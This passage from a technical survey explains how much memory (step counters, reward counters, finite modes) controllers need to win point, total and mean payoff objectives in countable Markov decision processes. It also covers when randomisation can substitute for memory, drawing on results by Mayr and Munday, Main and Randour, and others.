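
Suppose a controller has K memory modes. Every gadget with k(n) > K has more branches below the top than the controller has modes, so by the pigeonhole principle, two of these branches leave the controller in the same mode when it has to pick an option. The state is also the same, so the controller picks from the same distribution over options after both branches.

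The controller might still try to avoid errors by randomising, but neither kind of randomisation helps:

- Let the confused branches be i and j, with i < j. An option above j overspends after both branches. An option below i is riskier than option i and has no advantage over it. An option between i and j overspends after branch i, just as option j does, but carries a higher risk. The controller therefore does best with a mixture of options i and j, and the weighted-average argument applies to that mixture.
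- The controller may also update its memory at random after seeing the branch. But for each branch, one of the K modes gives the lowest probability of error in the current gadget. Always switching to that mode is at least as good as any random update, so it is enough to consider deterministic updates.

The bound on the probability of error in a gadget holds regardless of the controller's mode on entry and of what happened before, because chance draws a new branch each time and m_n is too large for an earlier surplus to matter. The bounds sum to infinity from any gadget onwards, so the probability of making no more errors is 0. With probability 1, the run therefore loses, either by falling into the trap or by having a negative net reward in infinitely many gadgets.

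Every strategy with a step counter and finite memory still wins with probability 0, even if it randomises. The step counter doesn't help because every gadget takes four steps, whichever branch and option the run goes through, so the state already determines the step count.

The controller can, however, find i from the total. If it has copied in all earlier gadgets, the total is 0 when it enters gadget n and i · m_n when it has to choose, so it can divide the total by m_n to get i. A reward counter is therefore enough to copy forever.

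Mayr and Munday note that the argument rules out both finite memory and memory that grows during the run, if the growing memory has fewer than k(n) − 1 modes in gadget n. In the safety example from the section on the step counter, the controller could use a count that grows far more slowly than the number of steps, because the count only set its level of caution. Here the memory has to identify one of k(n) + 1 branches, so the number of modes must grow as fast as the number of branches.

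### Skipping ahead

Copying avoids the trap forever with positive probability, but this probability may be well below 1 if the controller starts at the first gadget. Mayr and Munday raise the value to 1 by letting the controller skip any number of gadgets.

A chain of waiting states runs parallel to the gadgets. Moving along this chain takes as many steps as going through the gadgets, so the state still determines the step count. Each move between waiting states has reward −1. When the controller leaves the chain to enter a gadget, it receives a reward that cancels these losses and brings its total back to 0. If it skips the gadgets forever, its total tends to −∞ and it loses.

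The risk from copying has a finite sum over all gadgets, so the sum from gadget N onwards tends to 0 as N grows. A controller that skips far enough before copying wins with probability as close to 1 as desired. Skipping does not help a controller with finite memory, because the risk from its confusion has an infinite sum from every gadget onwards. The process therefore has value 1, but no strategy with a step counter and finite memory wins with positive probability.

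### Restarting after a loss

This process has no optimal strategy. Only the top option carries no risk, and a controller that always picks it overspends in infinitely many gadgets. Any other strategy has some chance of ending in the trap. The example therefore does not show whether optimal strategies, when they exist, also need a reward counter.

To settle this, Mayr and Munday replace each trap with a restart. A run that would have entered a trap instead receives a penalty that takes its total below −1. It then receives a reward that cancels the penalty and enters a new copy of the whole chain, where the controller can again skip ahead. Extra states on the shorter routes ensure that all paths to a given state still have the same length.

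The controller can now win with probability 1. In each copy, it skips far enough that copying avoids a restart with probability at least 1/2. The probability of at least r restarts is therefore at most 1/2^r, so the number of restarts is finite with probability 1. After the last restart, the controller copies correctly forever. Once it has stopped skipping and received its refund, its total is never negative again, so the run is winning.

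With a step counter and finite memory, the controller still wins with probability 0. If it restarts infinitely often, each penalty takes the total below −1, so the lim inf is at most −1. If it restarts only finitely often, it eventually stays in one copy of the chain. The argument for the original process then applies, so the controller overspends infinitely often with probability 1.

With infinite branching, a single process can require both counters. One such process starts with a fair coin toss that leads either to the chain with restarts or to the co-Büchi example with rewards. A controller with both counters can win with probability 1. A controller with only a step counter and finite memory loses in the chain, and one with only a reward counter and finite memory loses in the co-Büchi example, so each wins with probability at most 1/2.

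The following table gives the results for total payoffs. They are the same for ε-optimal strategies and for optimal strategies where these exist.

| Branching | Memory that suffices | Memory that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Reward counter | Step counter and finite memory |
| Infinite | Reward counter and step counter | Either counter alone with finite memory |

Randomisation does not change any of these entries. The strategies that establish the upper bounds are deterministic, and the examples also defeat randomised strategies.

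### Two successors, rational probabilities and small rewards

The gadgets have more and more branches, irrational probabilities and enormous rewards. Mayr and Munday change the process in three ways to show that the lower bound does not depend on any of these features.

First, they replace each choice among k(n) + 1 branches or options with a binary tree, in which every state has at most two successors. A choice among eight options, for example, becomes three successive choices, each between two successors. They set the probabilities in the random trees so that each branch keeps its original probability. The waiting states need a few more steps to match the longer gadgets.

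The second change replaces the probabilities δ_i(n) and ε_i(n) with rational numbers that are larger by less than 1/2^n. This raises the risk from copying a branch in gadget n by less than 3/2^n, so the sum of these risks is still finite. The risks from confusing two branches also rise, so their sum is still infinite.

Third, they spread each large reward over many steps. A transition with reward i · m_n becomes a chain of k(n) · m_n transitions, of which the first i · m_n have reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. With k(n) = 2 and m_n = 4, for example, every branch takes eight steps. Branch 1 has reward 1 in four of them, and branch 2 has reward 1 in all eight. The chains for the controller's options use −1 in place of 1. The zeros at the end make all the chains in a gadget equally long, so the arrival time still gives no information about the branch.

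The resulting process is acyclic, has at most two successors per state and uses only the rewards −1, 0 and 1. Its value is 1, but every strategy with only a step counter and finite memory wins with probability 0. The same changes work for the version with restarts, in which some strategy wins with probability 1.

### An opponent in place of chance

In Mayr and Munday's example, every finite-memory strategy must fail under the same fixed set of probabilities, so the logarithms must be tuned carefully. Bose, Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues obtain a similar lower bound for games without randomness, where an opponent can adapt its choices to the controller's strategy.

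In their game, the opponent first picks a number k, which gives the controller a reward of −2(k + 1) and takes the play to position k. At each position i, the controller can exit with a reward of i + 1, after which all rewards are 0, or delay. If it delays, the opponent picks a number j of at least 1 and moves the play to position i + j, with a reward of 1 − j. For instance, suppose the opponent picks k = 3, so the total starts at −8. If the controller delays four times and the opponent picks 1, 5, 2 and 1, the total falls by 5 to −13 and the play reaches position 12. Exiting there gives a reward of 13, so the final total is 0.

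In general, the opponent's later choices cancel out, and exiting after d delays gives a total of d − k − 1. The controller must therefore delay at least k + 1 times. But it must not delay forever, because no delay has a positive reward and the total would stay negative. A reward counter is enough to win, since the controller can exit as soon as its total at position i is at least −(i + 1). A step counter doesn't help, because all paths to a given position have the same length.

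For a controller with K modes, Bose and colleagues use the infinite form of Ramsey's theorem. If every pair of natural numbers has one of finitely many colours, the theorem guarantees an infinite set of numbers in which all pairs have the same colour. Here the colour of a pair of positions records the modes in which the controller exits at the lower position and how its memory changes on the path to the higher one. With K modes, there are only finitely many such colours.

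The opponent starts at a position k ≥ K in the infinite set and then moves only to other positions in this set, so the controller's memory changes by the same rule at every delay and the controller exits in the same modes everywhere. The controller loses either because it exits after fewer than K delays, which is too early, or because it returns to an earlier mode and never exits.

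## Mean payoff: when both counters are needed

In a finite process, the controller needs no memory to maximise its chance of keeping the long-run average reward at 0 or above. With countably many states, it may need both a step counter and a reward counter, even if the process is finitely branching. With either counter alone, the controller can fail completely, no matter how much finite memory it also has.

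### Older counterexamples

Mayr and Munday cite two textbook examples in which memoryless strategies fail. One, from Martin Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (1994), has no optimal MD strategy. The other, from Sheldon Ross's *Introduction to Stochastic Dynamic Programming* (1983), has no ε-optimal memoryless strategy, even with randomisation.

MD strategies can fail on a ladder where, on rung i, the controller can stay with reward −1/i or climb with reward −1. The controller wins by staying i times on rung i before climbing. When it leaves rung 100, its total is −200 after 5,150 steps, an average of about −0.04, and the average tends to 0 as it keeps climbing. An MD strategy either climbs forever, with an average of −1, or stays forever on some rung i, with an average of −1/i.

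A deterministic controller with ten memory modes also loses. On each rung it either climbs within ten steps or repeats a mode and stays there forever. If it never stops climbing, at least one step in ten has reward −1, so the lim inf of its average rewards is at most −1/10. Bose and Ibsen-Jensen note that Puterman's example already led to this conclusion about finite memory under finite branching.

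On this ladder, a controller without memory can still win by randomising, for example by leaving rung i with probability 1/i. But Ross's *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models* gives an early example in which no memoryless strategy is optimal, even with randomisation.

On a ladder with a risky way back to the bottom, no strategy of this kind is ε-optimal either. Each step up has reward −1 and each step down has reward 1. A controller that turns back at rung i falls with probability 1/2^i into a trap where every reward is −1. Otherwise it returns to the bottom with its total back at 0 and starts another trip.

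The controller can turn back at rung 10 on its first trip, rung 11 on its second, and so on. It then avoids the trap forever with probability above 0.998. The total falls to −100 on the trip to rung 100, but by then the run has taken about 10,000 steps, so the average is about −0.01. The dips in the average tend to 0 as the trips continue. Without memory, every trip has the same probability, below 1, of returning to the bottom. The controller therefore ends up in the trap or climbs forever, and loses in both cases.

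Feĭnberg (1980), in *An ε-optimal control of finite Markov chain with average reward criterion*, proved that for the expected average reward, processes with finitely many states have ε-optimal deterministic Markov strategies, even if states have infinitely many actions. Feĭnberg also constructed a process with countably many states and finitely many actions in each that has no ε-optimal Markov strategy, not even a randomised one. Because this example concerns an expected value, it does not directly settle the threshold objective.

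In infinite processes, the lim inf and lim sup of the averages can also differ, even on a single path without any choices. On the path with rewards 1, −2, 4, −8, … from the first section, the lim inf is −∞ and the lim sup is +∞. The average is about −17,476 after 20 steps and about 33,288 after 21.

### Dividing the total by the number of steps

Both counters together are always enough. Mayr and Munday prove this with the process A(M) from the first section, whose states contain both counters and whose point payoff is the mean payoff of M.

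A(M) already contains a step counter, so by the theorem on point payoffs it has an ε-optimal MD strategy, even with infinite branching. The controller can copy this strategy in M by using both counters. The same argument as for point payoffs shows that both counters are also enough for optimal strategies, where they exist.

The deadlines in the proof for point payoffs show how the controller uses the step number and the running total. If its average has to be at least −1/8 from step 1,000 onwards, its total must be at least −125 at step 1,000 and at least −250 at step 2,000. A total of −200 is too low at step 1,000 but high enough at step 2,000, so the controller needs both numbers to check whether it has met the condition.

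Total payoffs can also require both counters if the process is infinitely branching, but for a different reason. Turning the total payoff into a point payoff requires only the reward counter. The controller needs the step counter for the point payoff objective itself, because it has to take smaller and smaller risks as the run goes on. Under finite branching, it doesn't need the step counter for this purpose. But the mean payoff divides the total reward by the number of steps, so the controller may need the step counter even under finite branching.

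A(M) also gives an upper bound on the memory needed for the lim sup of the averages. By the results on the lim sup of single rewards, both counters and one bit are enough for ε-optimal strategies, and both counters alone are enough for optimal ones.

### Why a step counter is not enough

The copying chain from the previous section, in which the controller must subtract exactly as many units as chance added, also works for the mean payoff, but the loss from subtracting too much must now be large compared with the number of steps. With k(n) = 2 throughout, a net loss of one unit in the fourth gadget takes the total to −50 or lower. Each gadget takes four steps, so the average after 16 steps is at most −50/16, or about −3.1. The same mistake in the fifth gadget takes the average to −12.5 or lower. If the controller copies every branch once it stops skipping, its total and average stay at 0 or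 above.

The value is therefore still 1, but every strategy with a step counter and finite memory wins with probability 0. The same holds for optimal strategies in the version with restarts.

### A gadget with paths of different lengths

Mayr and Munday build a second chain to show that a reward counter is not enough. In this chain, the state already determines the total reward, so the counter adds no information, and the controller has to remember how long the path was.

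Gadget n again begins with a random branch i from 0 to k(n), with the same probabilities as before. Every branch has reward 0, and branch i takes n · m_n^i steps. All branches lead to the same controlled state, where the controller picks an option j and receives reward −m_n^j. A later transition gives reward +m_n^j, which cancels the loss. Option j has the same probability of ending in a trap as before, and this probability is smaller for larger j.

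The numbers m_n grow so fast that all other steps up to this payment, including those in earlier gadgets, number at most n · m_n. If i is at least 1, the run has therefore taken at most 2n · m_n^i steps when the controller pays. The controller has received refunds for all earlier payments, so its total is now −m_n^j and its average is at most

−m_n^j / (2n · m_n^i)

If j > i, this is at most −m_n/(2n), which is below −1 once m_n > 2n. If j = i, the average is at least −1/n, because the branch alone took n · m_n^i steps. So with copying, the dips tend to 0 as n grows, while a larger j takes the average below −1.

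For example, let n = 10 and m_n = 1,000. The next table shows the average just after the payment.

| Random branch | Option 1: pay 1,000 | Option 2: pay 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Branch 1: 10,000 steps | At least −0.1 | At most −50 |
| Branch 2: 10,000,000 steps | At least −0.0001 | At least −0.1 |

After branch 2, option 1 is good for the average but is more likely than option 2 to end in the trap. If a controller makes this choice in every gadget, the risks add up to infinity, as in the first copying chain. A controller therefore has to pick option 1 after branch 1 and option 2 after branch 2.

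A reward counter does not help with this choice, because the total is 0 whenever the controller picks an option, whichever branch the run took. With finite memory, the controller must confuse two branches in every gadget that has enough branches. Branch 0 is too short for the bound on the average, but the proof can leave out that branch because the number of branches grows without limit.

By the calculation in the previous section, the error probabilities sum to infinity. The run therefore ends in a trap or has an average below −1 infinitely often, so every strategy with a reward counter and finite memory wins with probability 0.

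With a step counter, however, the controller can tell which branch was taken. In the example, the run reaches the controlled state between steps 10,000 and 20,000 if it took branch 1, and later than step 10,000,000 if it took branch 2, so the controller can copy every branch. Waiting states again let it skip as many gadgets as it likes before it starts, so the value of the process is 1. If the traps are replaced with restarts, the controller can win with probability 1, but with only finite memory and a reward counter its probability of winning is still 0.

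### One process that needs both counters

As with total payoffs, a single process that starts with a coin toss between the two chains requires both counters. Its value is 1, but a controller with only one counter and finite memory wins with probability at most 1/2. If both chains have restarts, optimal strategies also need both counters.

Both chains are finitely branching and acyclic. So finite branching does not reduce the memory needed for the mean payoff, although it makes the step counter unnecessary for point and total payoffs.

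### Does the lower bound need large rewards?

Both chains can be made to work with at most two successors per state by using binary trees, and with rational probabilities by using rational approximations. The published proofs require rewards of different sizes.

| What the state determines | Strategies that win with probability 0 | Rewards in the published proof |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Step counter and finite memory | Unbounded integers |
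| Total reward | Reward counter and finite memory | −1, 0 and 1 |

In the chain with paths of different lengths, the controller can receive each negative reward in steps of −1. A reward of −1,000,000 then takes 1,000,000 steps. If the controller receives it after branch 1 in the example above, its total is −1,000,000 after at most 1,020,000 steps, so the average is at most about −0.98 instead of −50. Mayr and Munday show that once m_n is large enough, such a mistake always brings the average to −1/2 or lower, so the controller still loses. Copying remains safe because the additional steps cannot bring the average below −1/n.

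In the chain where the state determines the number of steps, confusing two neighbouring branches still ruins the total payoff but no longer the mean payoff, because the rewards are too small relative to the number of steps. Every random branch and every option now takes k(n) · m_n steps, so the number of steps grows with the possible loss. Suppose k(n) = 100. If the controller picks option 1 after branch 0, it loses m_n, but the run has already spent 100 · m_n steps on the branch, so the average falls only to about −0.01. In general, such a loss takes the average to about −1/k(n), which tends to 0.

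Mayr and Munday therefore leave open whether this lower bound holds for bounded rewards. They remark that one bit would be enough for the controller, because remembering whether the branch was in the upper or lower half would keep the average at about −1/k(n) at worst. The introduction to the 2021 version gives the lower bounds for rewards −1, 0 and 1 without mentioning this exception. No later paper appears to have settled the question for MDPs; the 2024 results of Bose and Ibsen-Jensen concern games without chance.

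The remark about one bit seems mistaken. With k(n) = 100, the lower half contains branches 0 to 50, and the bit does not distinguish between them. If the controller picks option 50 after every one of these branches, it loses 50 units after branch 0. Its total is about −50 · m_n after about 150 · m_n steps, so its average is about −1/3. If it picks a smaller option, it takes too large a risk after branch 50. The average stays near −1/k(n) only if the controller never picks an option more than about one unit above the branch, and one bit cannot ensure this without adding too much risk.

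A coarser version of the original argument suggests that every finite memory fails. Let the controller have K modes, and choose K + 1 evenly spaced branches below the top one. Two of them must leave the controller in the same mode, and for large k(n) they are at least about k(n)/K units apart. Call them i and j, with i smaller than j. The controller can then make two kinds of error:

- If it picks option j or a larger one, it loses at least about k(n)/K units after branch i. The gadget takes about 2k(n) · m_n steps and the earlier gadgets add few, so the average falls to about −1/(2K) or lower. This bound does not tend to 0 as n grows.
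- If it picks an option below j, it may fall into the trap after branch j. The probability that chance selects branch j and the run then enters the trap is at least ε_(k(n)−1)(n), as in the proof for total payoffs.

The probabilities sum to infinity for both kinds of error, and also for any random mixture of the two. Therefore, with probability 1, the controller either falls into the trap or infinitely often has an average of about −1/(2K) or lower. This reasoning extends the lower bound to rewards −1, 0 and 1, but it is not part of the published proof.

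### Memory that grows too slowly

The previous section's result on growing memory also holds for the mean payoff in the copying chain with large rewards. Mayr and Munday show that fewer than k(n) − 1 modes in gadget n are not enough, even if the number of modes tends to infinity.

They contrast this with a process in which any unbounded growth is enough. The first ladder in this section has the same property for deterministic controllers. If the controller can use f modes on rung i, it can stay f − 1 times and then climb. Its average reward on that rung is

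−(1 + (f − 1)/i) / f

The average is about −0.101 with 10 modes on rung 1,000, and about −0.01 with 100 modes on rung 1,000,000. It tends to 0 as long as f grows without bound, however slowly. Here the memory is needed only to delay the next climb.

With rewards of only −1, 0 and 1, slowly growing memory is enough in the copying chain as well. The controller can divide the branches below the top one into f groups of similar size, remember the group, and pick the option for its largest branch. It then loses at most about k(n)/f units, so its average falls to about −1/f at worst, and these dips tend to 0 if f tends to infinity. The risk of falling into the trap stays small because the largest branch in each group is much more likely than the others. The total risk is at most about twice that of copying exactly, so its sum is still finite. Finite memory fails for both sizes of reward, but only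 large rewards require the controller to identify the branch exactly.

With large rewards, a controller that can choose freely among k(n) + 1 modes in gadget n needs neither counter, because it can store the branch directly.

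## Why randomising does not help here, and where it does

With unlimited memory, randomising does not help a controller in an MDP, because for every randomised strategy some deterministic strategy wins with at least the same probability. However, the deterministic strategy may need more memory, so randomising can help when memory is limited. Showing that it does not reduce the memory needed for a particular objective requires a separate proof.

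### Drawing the random numbers in advance

Suppose that after some history, a randomised strategy σ picks move a with probability 0.3 and move b with probability 0.7. The controller can do this by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and picking a if the number is at most 0.3, and b otherwise. If there are more moves, it divides the interval into more pieces, infinitely many if necessary. It draws a fresh number at every step, so a whole run uses a list x = (x₀, x₁, x₂, …).

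The controller can draw the whole list x before the run starts without changing the probabilities, because the numbers are independent of each other and of the random moves in the process. Once x is fixed, the controller makes no further random choices. The history determines how it divides the interval, and the number of steps so far determines which entry it uses. Each list x therefore gives a deterministic strategy σ_x.

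Let w(x) be the probability that σ_x wins. By Fubini's theorem, we can average over the random moves of the process first and over the lists afterwards, so the probability that σ wins is the average of w(x) over all lists. An average cannot be larger than all the numbers in it, so for some list x the deterministic strategy σ_x does at least as well as σ. If σ wins with probability 0.6, for example, some σ_x wins with probability at least 0.6.

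*Randomness for Free* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2010) proves this for all countable processes in which the controller has finitely many actions. So restricting the controller to deterministic strategies does not change the value. If a randomised strategy is optimal, σ_x is optimal for almost every x, because no σ_x can win with a probability above the value. The same argument works for an expected payoff if the expectation is finite.

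### When the deterministic strategy needs more memory

Suppose a state s has two moves, one to a and one to b, and both lead straight back to s. The controller wins if it visits both a and b infinitely often. An MD strategy always makes the same move at s, so it loses. A memoryless controller that tosses a fair coin at every visit to s wins with probability 1.

If this controller draws its coin tosses in advance, it gets a fixed infinite sequence such as a, b, b, a, …. To follow the sequence, it must keep track of which entry comes next. A deterministic controller with finite memory can produce only sequences that eventually repeat a cycle. There are countably many of these, and each has probability 0, so the drawn sequence almost certainly requires infinite memory. Alternating between a and b takes only one bit, but the averaging argument does not lead to this strategy.

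The extra memory is necessary because the strategy needs a new coin toss each time the run returns to s. In an acyclic process, randomising never saves memory, because no run visits a state twice. Suppose a strategy randomises and has K memory modes. Before the run starts, the controller can draw a table containing the initial mode, one move for every pair of a controlled state and a mode, and one new mode for every pair of a transition and a mode. The run uses each entry at most once, so drawing the entries in advance is equivalent to drawing them during the run. Each table describes a deterministic strategy with the same K modes, and by the averaging argument one of these does at least as well as the randomised strategy from the given starting state.

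The result extends to all processes if the controller has a step counter, because the step count can be written into the state. For every randomised strategy that uses a step counter and k bits of memory, some deterministic strategy with the same memory wins with at least the same probability from the given start. When the controller can see the state and wants to maximise the probability of a single objective, randomising can replace memory only if the process has cycles and the controller has no step counter.

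In an acyclic process, if the controller picks a certain move with probability p, its probability of winning is a weighted average of the results for p = 0 and p = 1, so one of these extremes is at least as good as any mixture. In the example with a and b, however, the controller moves to a with the same probability p at infinitely many visits. It wins with probability 0 if p is 0 or 1, and with probability 1 for every p in between.

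### What a randomised Markov strategy can copy

For any strategy, a controller with a step counter and random moves can match the probability of each state-move pair at each step taken separately. *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) proves this for processes with finitely many states and decisions. Given a strategy σ, let q(a | s, n) be the probability that σ picks move a if the run is in state s after n steps. The controller picks a with this probability whenever the run is in s after n steps.

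The proof is by induction on n and also works with countably many states. If both strategies are equally likely to be in each state after n steps, they are also equally likely to be in that state and make a given move, so the next state has the same distribution under both. The copy therefore has the same expected reward at every step, and the same probability of meeting a deadline if the process stays in the target once it gets there.

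The copy may still lose where the original wins, because the objective can depend on how events at different steps are related. In the matching game from the first section, the one-bit strategy names heads half the time, always after a toss of heads. Its copy names heads equally often but independently of the toss, so it wins the infinite game with probability 0 instead of 1.

The chain of trees that showed why Büchi objectives need an extra bit gives a more surprising example. If the one-bit strategy skips the first 100 trees, its expected number of fatal red moves is below 0.01, and its expected number of visits to green states is infinite. The copy has the same expectations, so it avoids all red moves with probability above 0.99, but by the theorem of Kiefer and colleagues it wins with probability 0. Almost every run of the copy visits green states only finitely many times, and the expected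 number of visits is infinite only because a few runs make very many.

### "Does not help" as a theorem about an objective

Mayr and Munday note that randomisation does not help for their lim inf objectives on point, total and mean payoffs. Deterministic strategies with the stated memory are always good enough, and in some processes strategies with less memory fail even if they randomise.

Randomising can still help in particular processes. On the mean-payoff ladder where staying on rung i has reward −1/i, a memoryless controller can win by leaving each rung at random, but every deterministic controller with finite memory loses. The ladder therefore cannot be used to prove a lower bound for randomised strategies, so Mayr and Munday use the copying chains instead. For optimal lim sup strategies with real rewards, no such lower bound exists, because memoryless randomised strategies are always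 enough.

In a copying chain, a controller with too little memory cannot distinguish two random branches in every late gadget. Let A_n be the probability of an error in gadget n if the controller always picks the option that matches the first branch, and B_n the probability if it always picks the option that matches the second. As in the section on the reward counter, a random mixture of the two options errs with probability at least the smaller of A_n and B_n.

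Every choice of mixtures fails if the smaller of A_n and B_n has an infinite sum over all gadgets. It is not enough for A_n and B_n each to have an infinite sum, because the controller can change the mixture from gadget to gadget. Suppose A_n were 1/n for even n and 1/n² for odd n, and B_n the other way round. Both sums would be infinite, but a controller that always picked the better option would have a risk of 1/n² in every gadget, and these risks have a finite sum. In the copying chain, taking an unnecessary risk of the trap is always a far less likely error than giving up too much reward. In the simplified chain with three branches in every gadget, for example, the two probabilities in gadget 1,000,000 are about 0.00000003 and 0.07 when the controller confuses the lowest two branches. The smaller probabilities have an infinite sum, so no mixture works.

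Random memory updates do not help in the copying chains either, because the controller can always switch to the best available mode instead. Mayr and Munday stress that this works because each gadget has only one decision and one probability to minimise, and they do not claim that random updates are useless in general. For acyclic processes, the table of advance draws gives a more general reason, since it includes the memory updates as well as the moves. If every deterministic controller with K modes fails in such a process, so does every randomised one with K modes.

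The table does not cover the safety example with states s and t, which has a cycle. Randomising fails there because each of the finitely many modes has a positive risk, so the risk in every round is at least the smallest of these.

### Random starts, random moves and random updates

A controller with finite memory can randomise its initial mode, its moves or its updates. With unlimited memory, it makes no difference which of these it randomises. Strauch and Veinott (1966), in *A property of sequential control processes*, showed that in finite processes a single rule can produce the same probabilities as a random choice between strategies at the start. For example, a controller that tosses a coin at the start and then always plays a or always plays b could get the same result by choosing its first move at random and repeating it forever. Game theorists know the general equivalence as Kuhn's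 theorem.

*Different strokes in randomised strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) shows that the equivalence does not hold with finite memory. It compares the probability distributions over runs that each type of controller can produce. A process with one state and two moves, a and b, is enough to show that the types differ.

| Behaviour | Possible with | Impossible with |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin for every move | Random moves | Random initial mode only |
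| With probability 1/2 always play b, otherwise toss a fair coin for every move | Random initial mode and random moves | Random moves only |
| Play b once, then with probability 1/2 play b forever, otherwise toss a coin until a comes up and start again | Random updates only | Random initial mode and random moves |
| Always play a or always play b, with probability 1/2 each | Random initial mode | Random updates only |

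The first behaviour gives every run probability 0. A controller that randomises only its initial mode randomly picks one of finitely many deterministic strategies, so it gives at least one run positive probability.

In the second behaviour, the controller may play a at any time, but with probability 1/2 it never does. As an observer sees more b's and no a, the probability that the next move is a falls from 1/4 to 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on, because the controller is increasingly likely to be one that always plays b. If only the moves are random, the observer can work out the mode from the history. Each of the finitely many modes has a fixed probability of playing a, so the probability cannot keep falling without reaching 0. If it never reaches 0, the controller is certain to play a eventually.

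The third behaviour requires a new hidden decision after every a. Without random updates, all hidden information comes from the initial mode. Each a the controller plays rules out at least one of the finitely many possible initial modes.

A finite-memory controller with random updates and either a random initial mode or random moves can do everything a fully randomised one can. But leaving out one kind of randomness can require many more modes. Suppose the controller secretly picks a number m from 1 to n at the start. Chance repeatedly sends it to one of n numbered states, where it plays a special move if the state's number is m and a neutral move otherwise. Eventually chance sends it to a final state, where it reveals m. The controller needs n modes if it can choose its initial mode at random. If only its moves are random, it has to remember which numbers it has ruled out by playing the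 neutral move. Main and Randour show that this takes at least 2^n − 1 modes, which is 1,023 for n = 10.

These comparisons concern whole distributions over runs, so a richer class of strategies need not have a higher probability of winning. If moves and updates are deterministic, randomising the initial mode never helps with a single objective, because one of the possible initial modes does at least as well as the mixture. In *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies*, Cristau, David and Horn (2010) noted that many problems about graph games had been solved for random moves but were still open for random initial modes and for the general case.

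### Trading memory for coin tosses in finite processes

The example with a and b extends to any number of places. If the controller has to visit each of k places infinitely often from s, a deterministic strategy needs k memory modes, because with m modes it repeats a cycle that contains at most m visits to s. A controller that chooses among the k places at random needs no memory.

This is a simple case of a *Streett* objective, a list of conditions of the form "if the run visits R infinitely often, it also visits G infinitely often". *Dicing on the Streett* (Horn, 2007) describes such an objective as strong fairness, where the system eventually fulfils every request that is enabled again and again. In the example, every visit to s is a request for each of the k places.

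In *Trading memory for randomness* (2004), Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger proved that finite MDPs have memoryless randomised optimal strategies for all *Muller* objectives. In a Muller objective, the set of states visited infinitely often determines whether a run wins. Streett and parity objectives are examples.

The proof uses *end components*, which are sets of states in which the controller can stay forever and get from any state to any other with probability 1. In a finite process, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component with probability 1, whatever the strategy. We call an end component winning if a run wins by visiting exactly its states infinitely often.

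Inside a winning end component, the controller can choose at random among all the moves that stay in it. This gives a finite Markov chain in which every state can reach every other, so the run visits all of them infinitely often with probability 1. Outside such components, the controller needs only an MD strategy that maximises the probability of reaching one.

Two winning end components may overlap, and their union may be losing. In that case, the controller fixes its moves in one component and, from the remaining states of the other, heads for the first, which it can reach with probability 1. Repeating this gives a set of disjoint winning components, and the controller's probability of reaching one of them is as high as before.

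Randomising cannot always replace memory, even in finite processes. Suppose the controller must also visit a at least once in every ten visits to s. Alternating still works, but a memoryless controller that flips a fair coin will, with probability 1, eventually choose b ten times in a row and lose. The coin works for Muller objectives because they don't limit the time between visits to a state.

With rewards, randomising can also fall short of what memory achieves. Suppose each visit to a earns 1 and each visit to b earns 0, and the goal is to maximise the average reward per visit while still visiting b infinitely often. If the controller picks b with a fixed probability p > 0, the average is 1 − p, which can be arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to it. A controller with a step counter can pick b only on visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that the average tends to 1. Finite memory cannot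 achieve this, even with random moves and memory updates, because the controller either stops visiting b or visits it with a positive long-run frequency.

In countable Markov decision processes, randomisation cannot always replace memory for Muller objectives. Büchi objectives are a special case of Muller objectives, and even a randomised strategy may need a step counter and one bit of memory for them.

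### Several payoffs at once

When the controller has to meet several requirements, randomising can help even with unlimited memory. Suppose the controller chooses once between a move that achieves only objective A and a move that achieves only objective B, and it must achieve each with probability at least 1/2. It can do this by tossing a fair coin. The process has no random moves, so a deterministic strategy achieves one objective with probability 1 and the other with probability 0, however much memory it uses.

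The averaging argument gives one deterministic strategy that is good enough for A and one that is good enough for B, but the two may differ. If the process had tossed a fair coin earlier, the controller could use that result instead of tossing its own coin, but it might need one bit of memory to store it.

Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, describe a commuter who can cycle to work or wait for a train that a strike may delay. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 time units with probability above 90%, and to take less than 27 time units on average. No deterministic strategy meets both requirements, but the commuter can meet them by choosing at random, before setting out, between always trying the train and trying it twice before cycling.

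Main and Randour prove that if d payoffs have finite expectations under every strategy, the controller can obtain any achievable combination of expected payoffs by choosing at random, at the start, between at most d + 1 deterministic strategies. For two payoffs, each strategy corresponds to a point in the plane. Every achievable point is either the point of a deterministic strategy, on a line segment between two such points, or in a triangle with three such points as corners. It is therefore a weighted average of those points, and the weights are the probabilities for the random choice. If expectations are always well defined but some are infinite, the controller can still approximate every achievable combination in this way.

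For many common payoffs in finite processes, deterministic finite-memory strategies are enough for the corners. The controller then needs only finite memory and a random initial mode, which would not help with a single objective.

If the payoffs have a strict order of priority, the controller does not need to randomise. Suppose it compares strategies by the first payoff and uses the second only to break ties. A randomised strategy's payoffs are averages over its deterministic components σ_x, so either some component has a higher first payoff than the strategy, or almost all components have the same first payoff as the strategy. In the second case, one of these components has a second payoff at least as high as the strategy's. The same reasoning works for any number of payoffs, and Main and Randour conclude that for every randomised strategy, some deterministic strategy is at least as good.

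### Hidden states and simultaneous moves

The averaging argument also holds when the controller cannot see the exact state. If σ uses only what the controller has observed, so does every σ_x, because the random numbers contain no information about the state. Chatterjee and colleagues prove their theorem in this more general setting.

When states are hidden and memory is limited, randomisation can help even with reachability, which needs neither memory nor randomisation when the states are visible. Suppose the controller starts in one of two rooms that look the same, with probability 1/2 each. The left door leads to the target in one room and the right door in the other, and the wrong door is locked. A memoryless deterministic controller always tries the same door, so it succeeds with probability 1/2. A memoryless controller that tosses a coin before every attempt eventually succeeds with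 probability 1. A deterministic controller with one bit of memory succeeds within two attempts by trying the left door and then the right.

Now suppose an opponent who knows the controller's strategy picks the room before every attempt, and the controller still cannot tell the rooms apart. However much a deterministic controller remembers, the opponent can predict its every move and always pick the room where its next door is locked. If the controller instead tosses a coin to choose the door, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2 whatever the opponent does, so the controller reaches the target with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a game of this kind.

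The same thing happens if the opponent picks the room at the same time as the controller picks the door. Against any fixed plan of the opponent, some deterministic strategy does at least as well as the coin, but the opponent can defeat that strategy with a different plan.

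## Stochastic games: memory against an opponent

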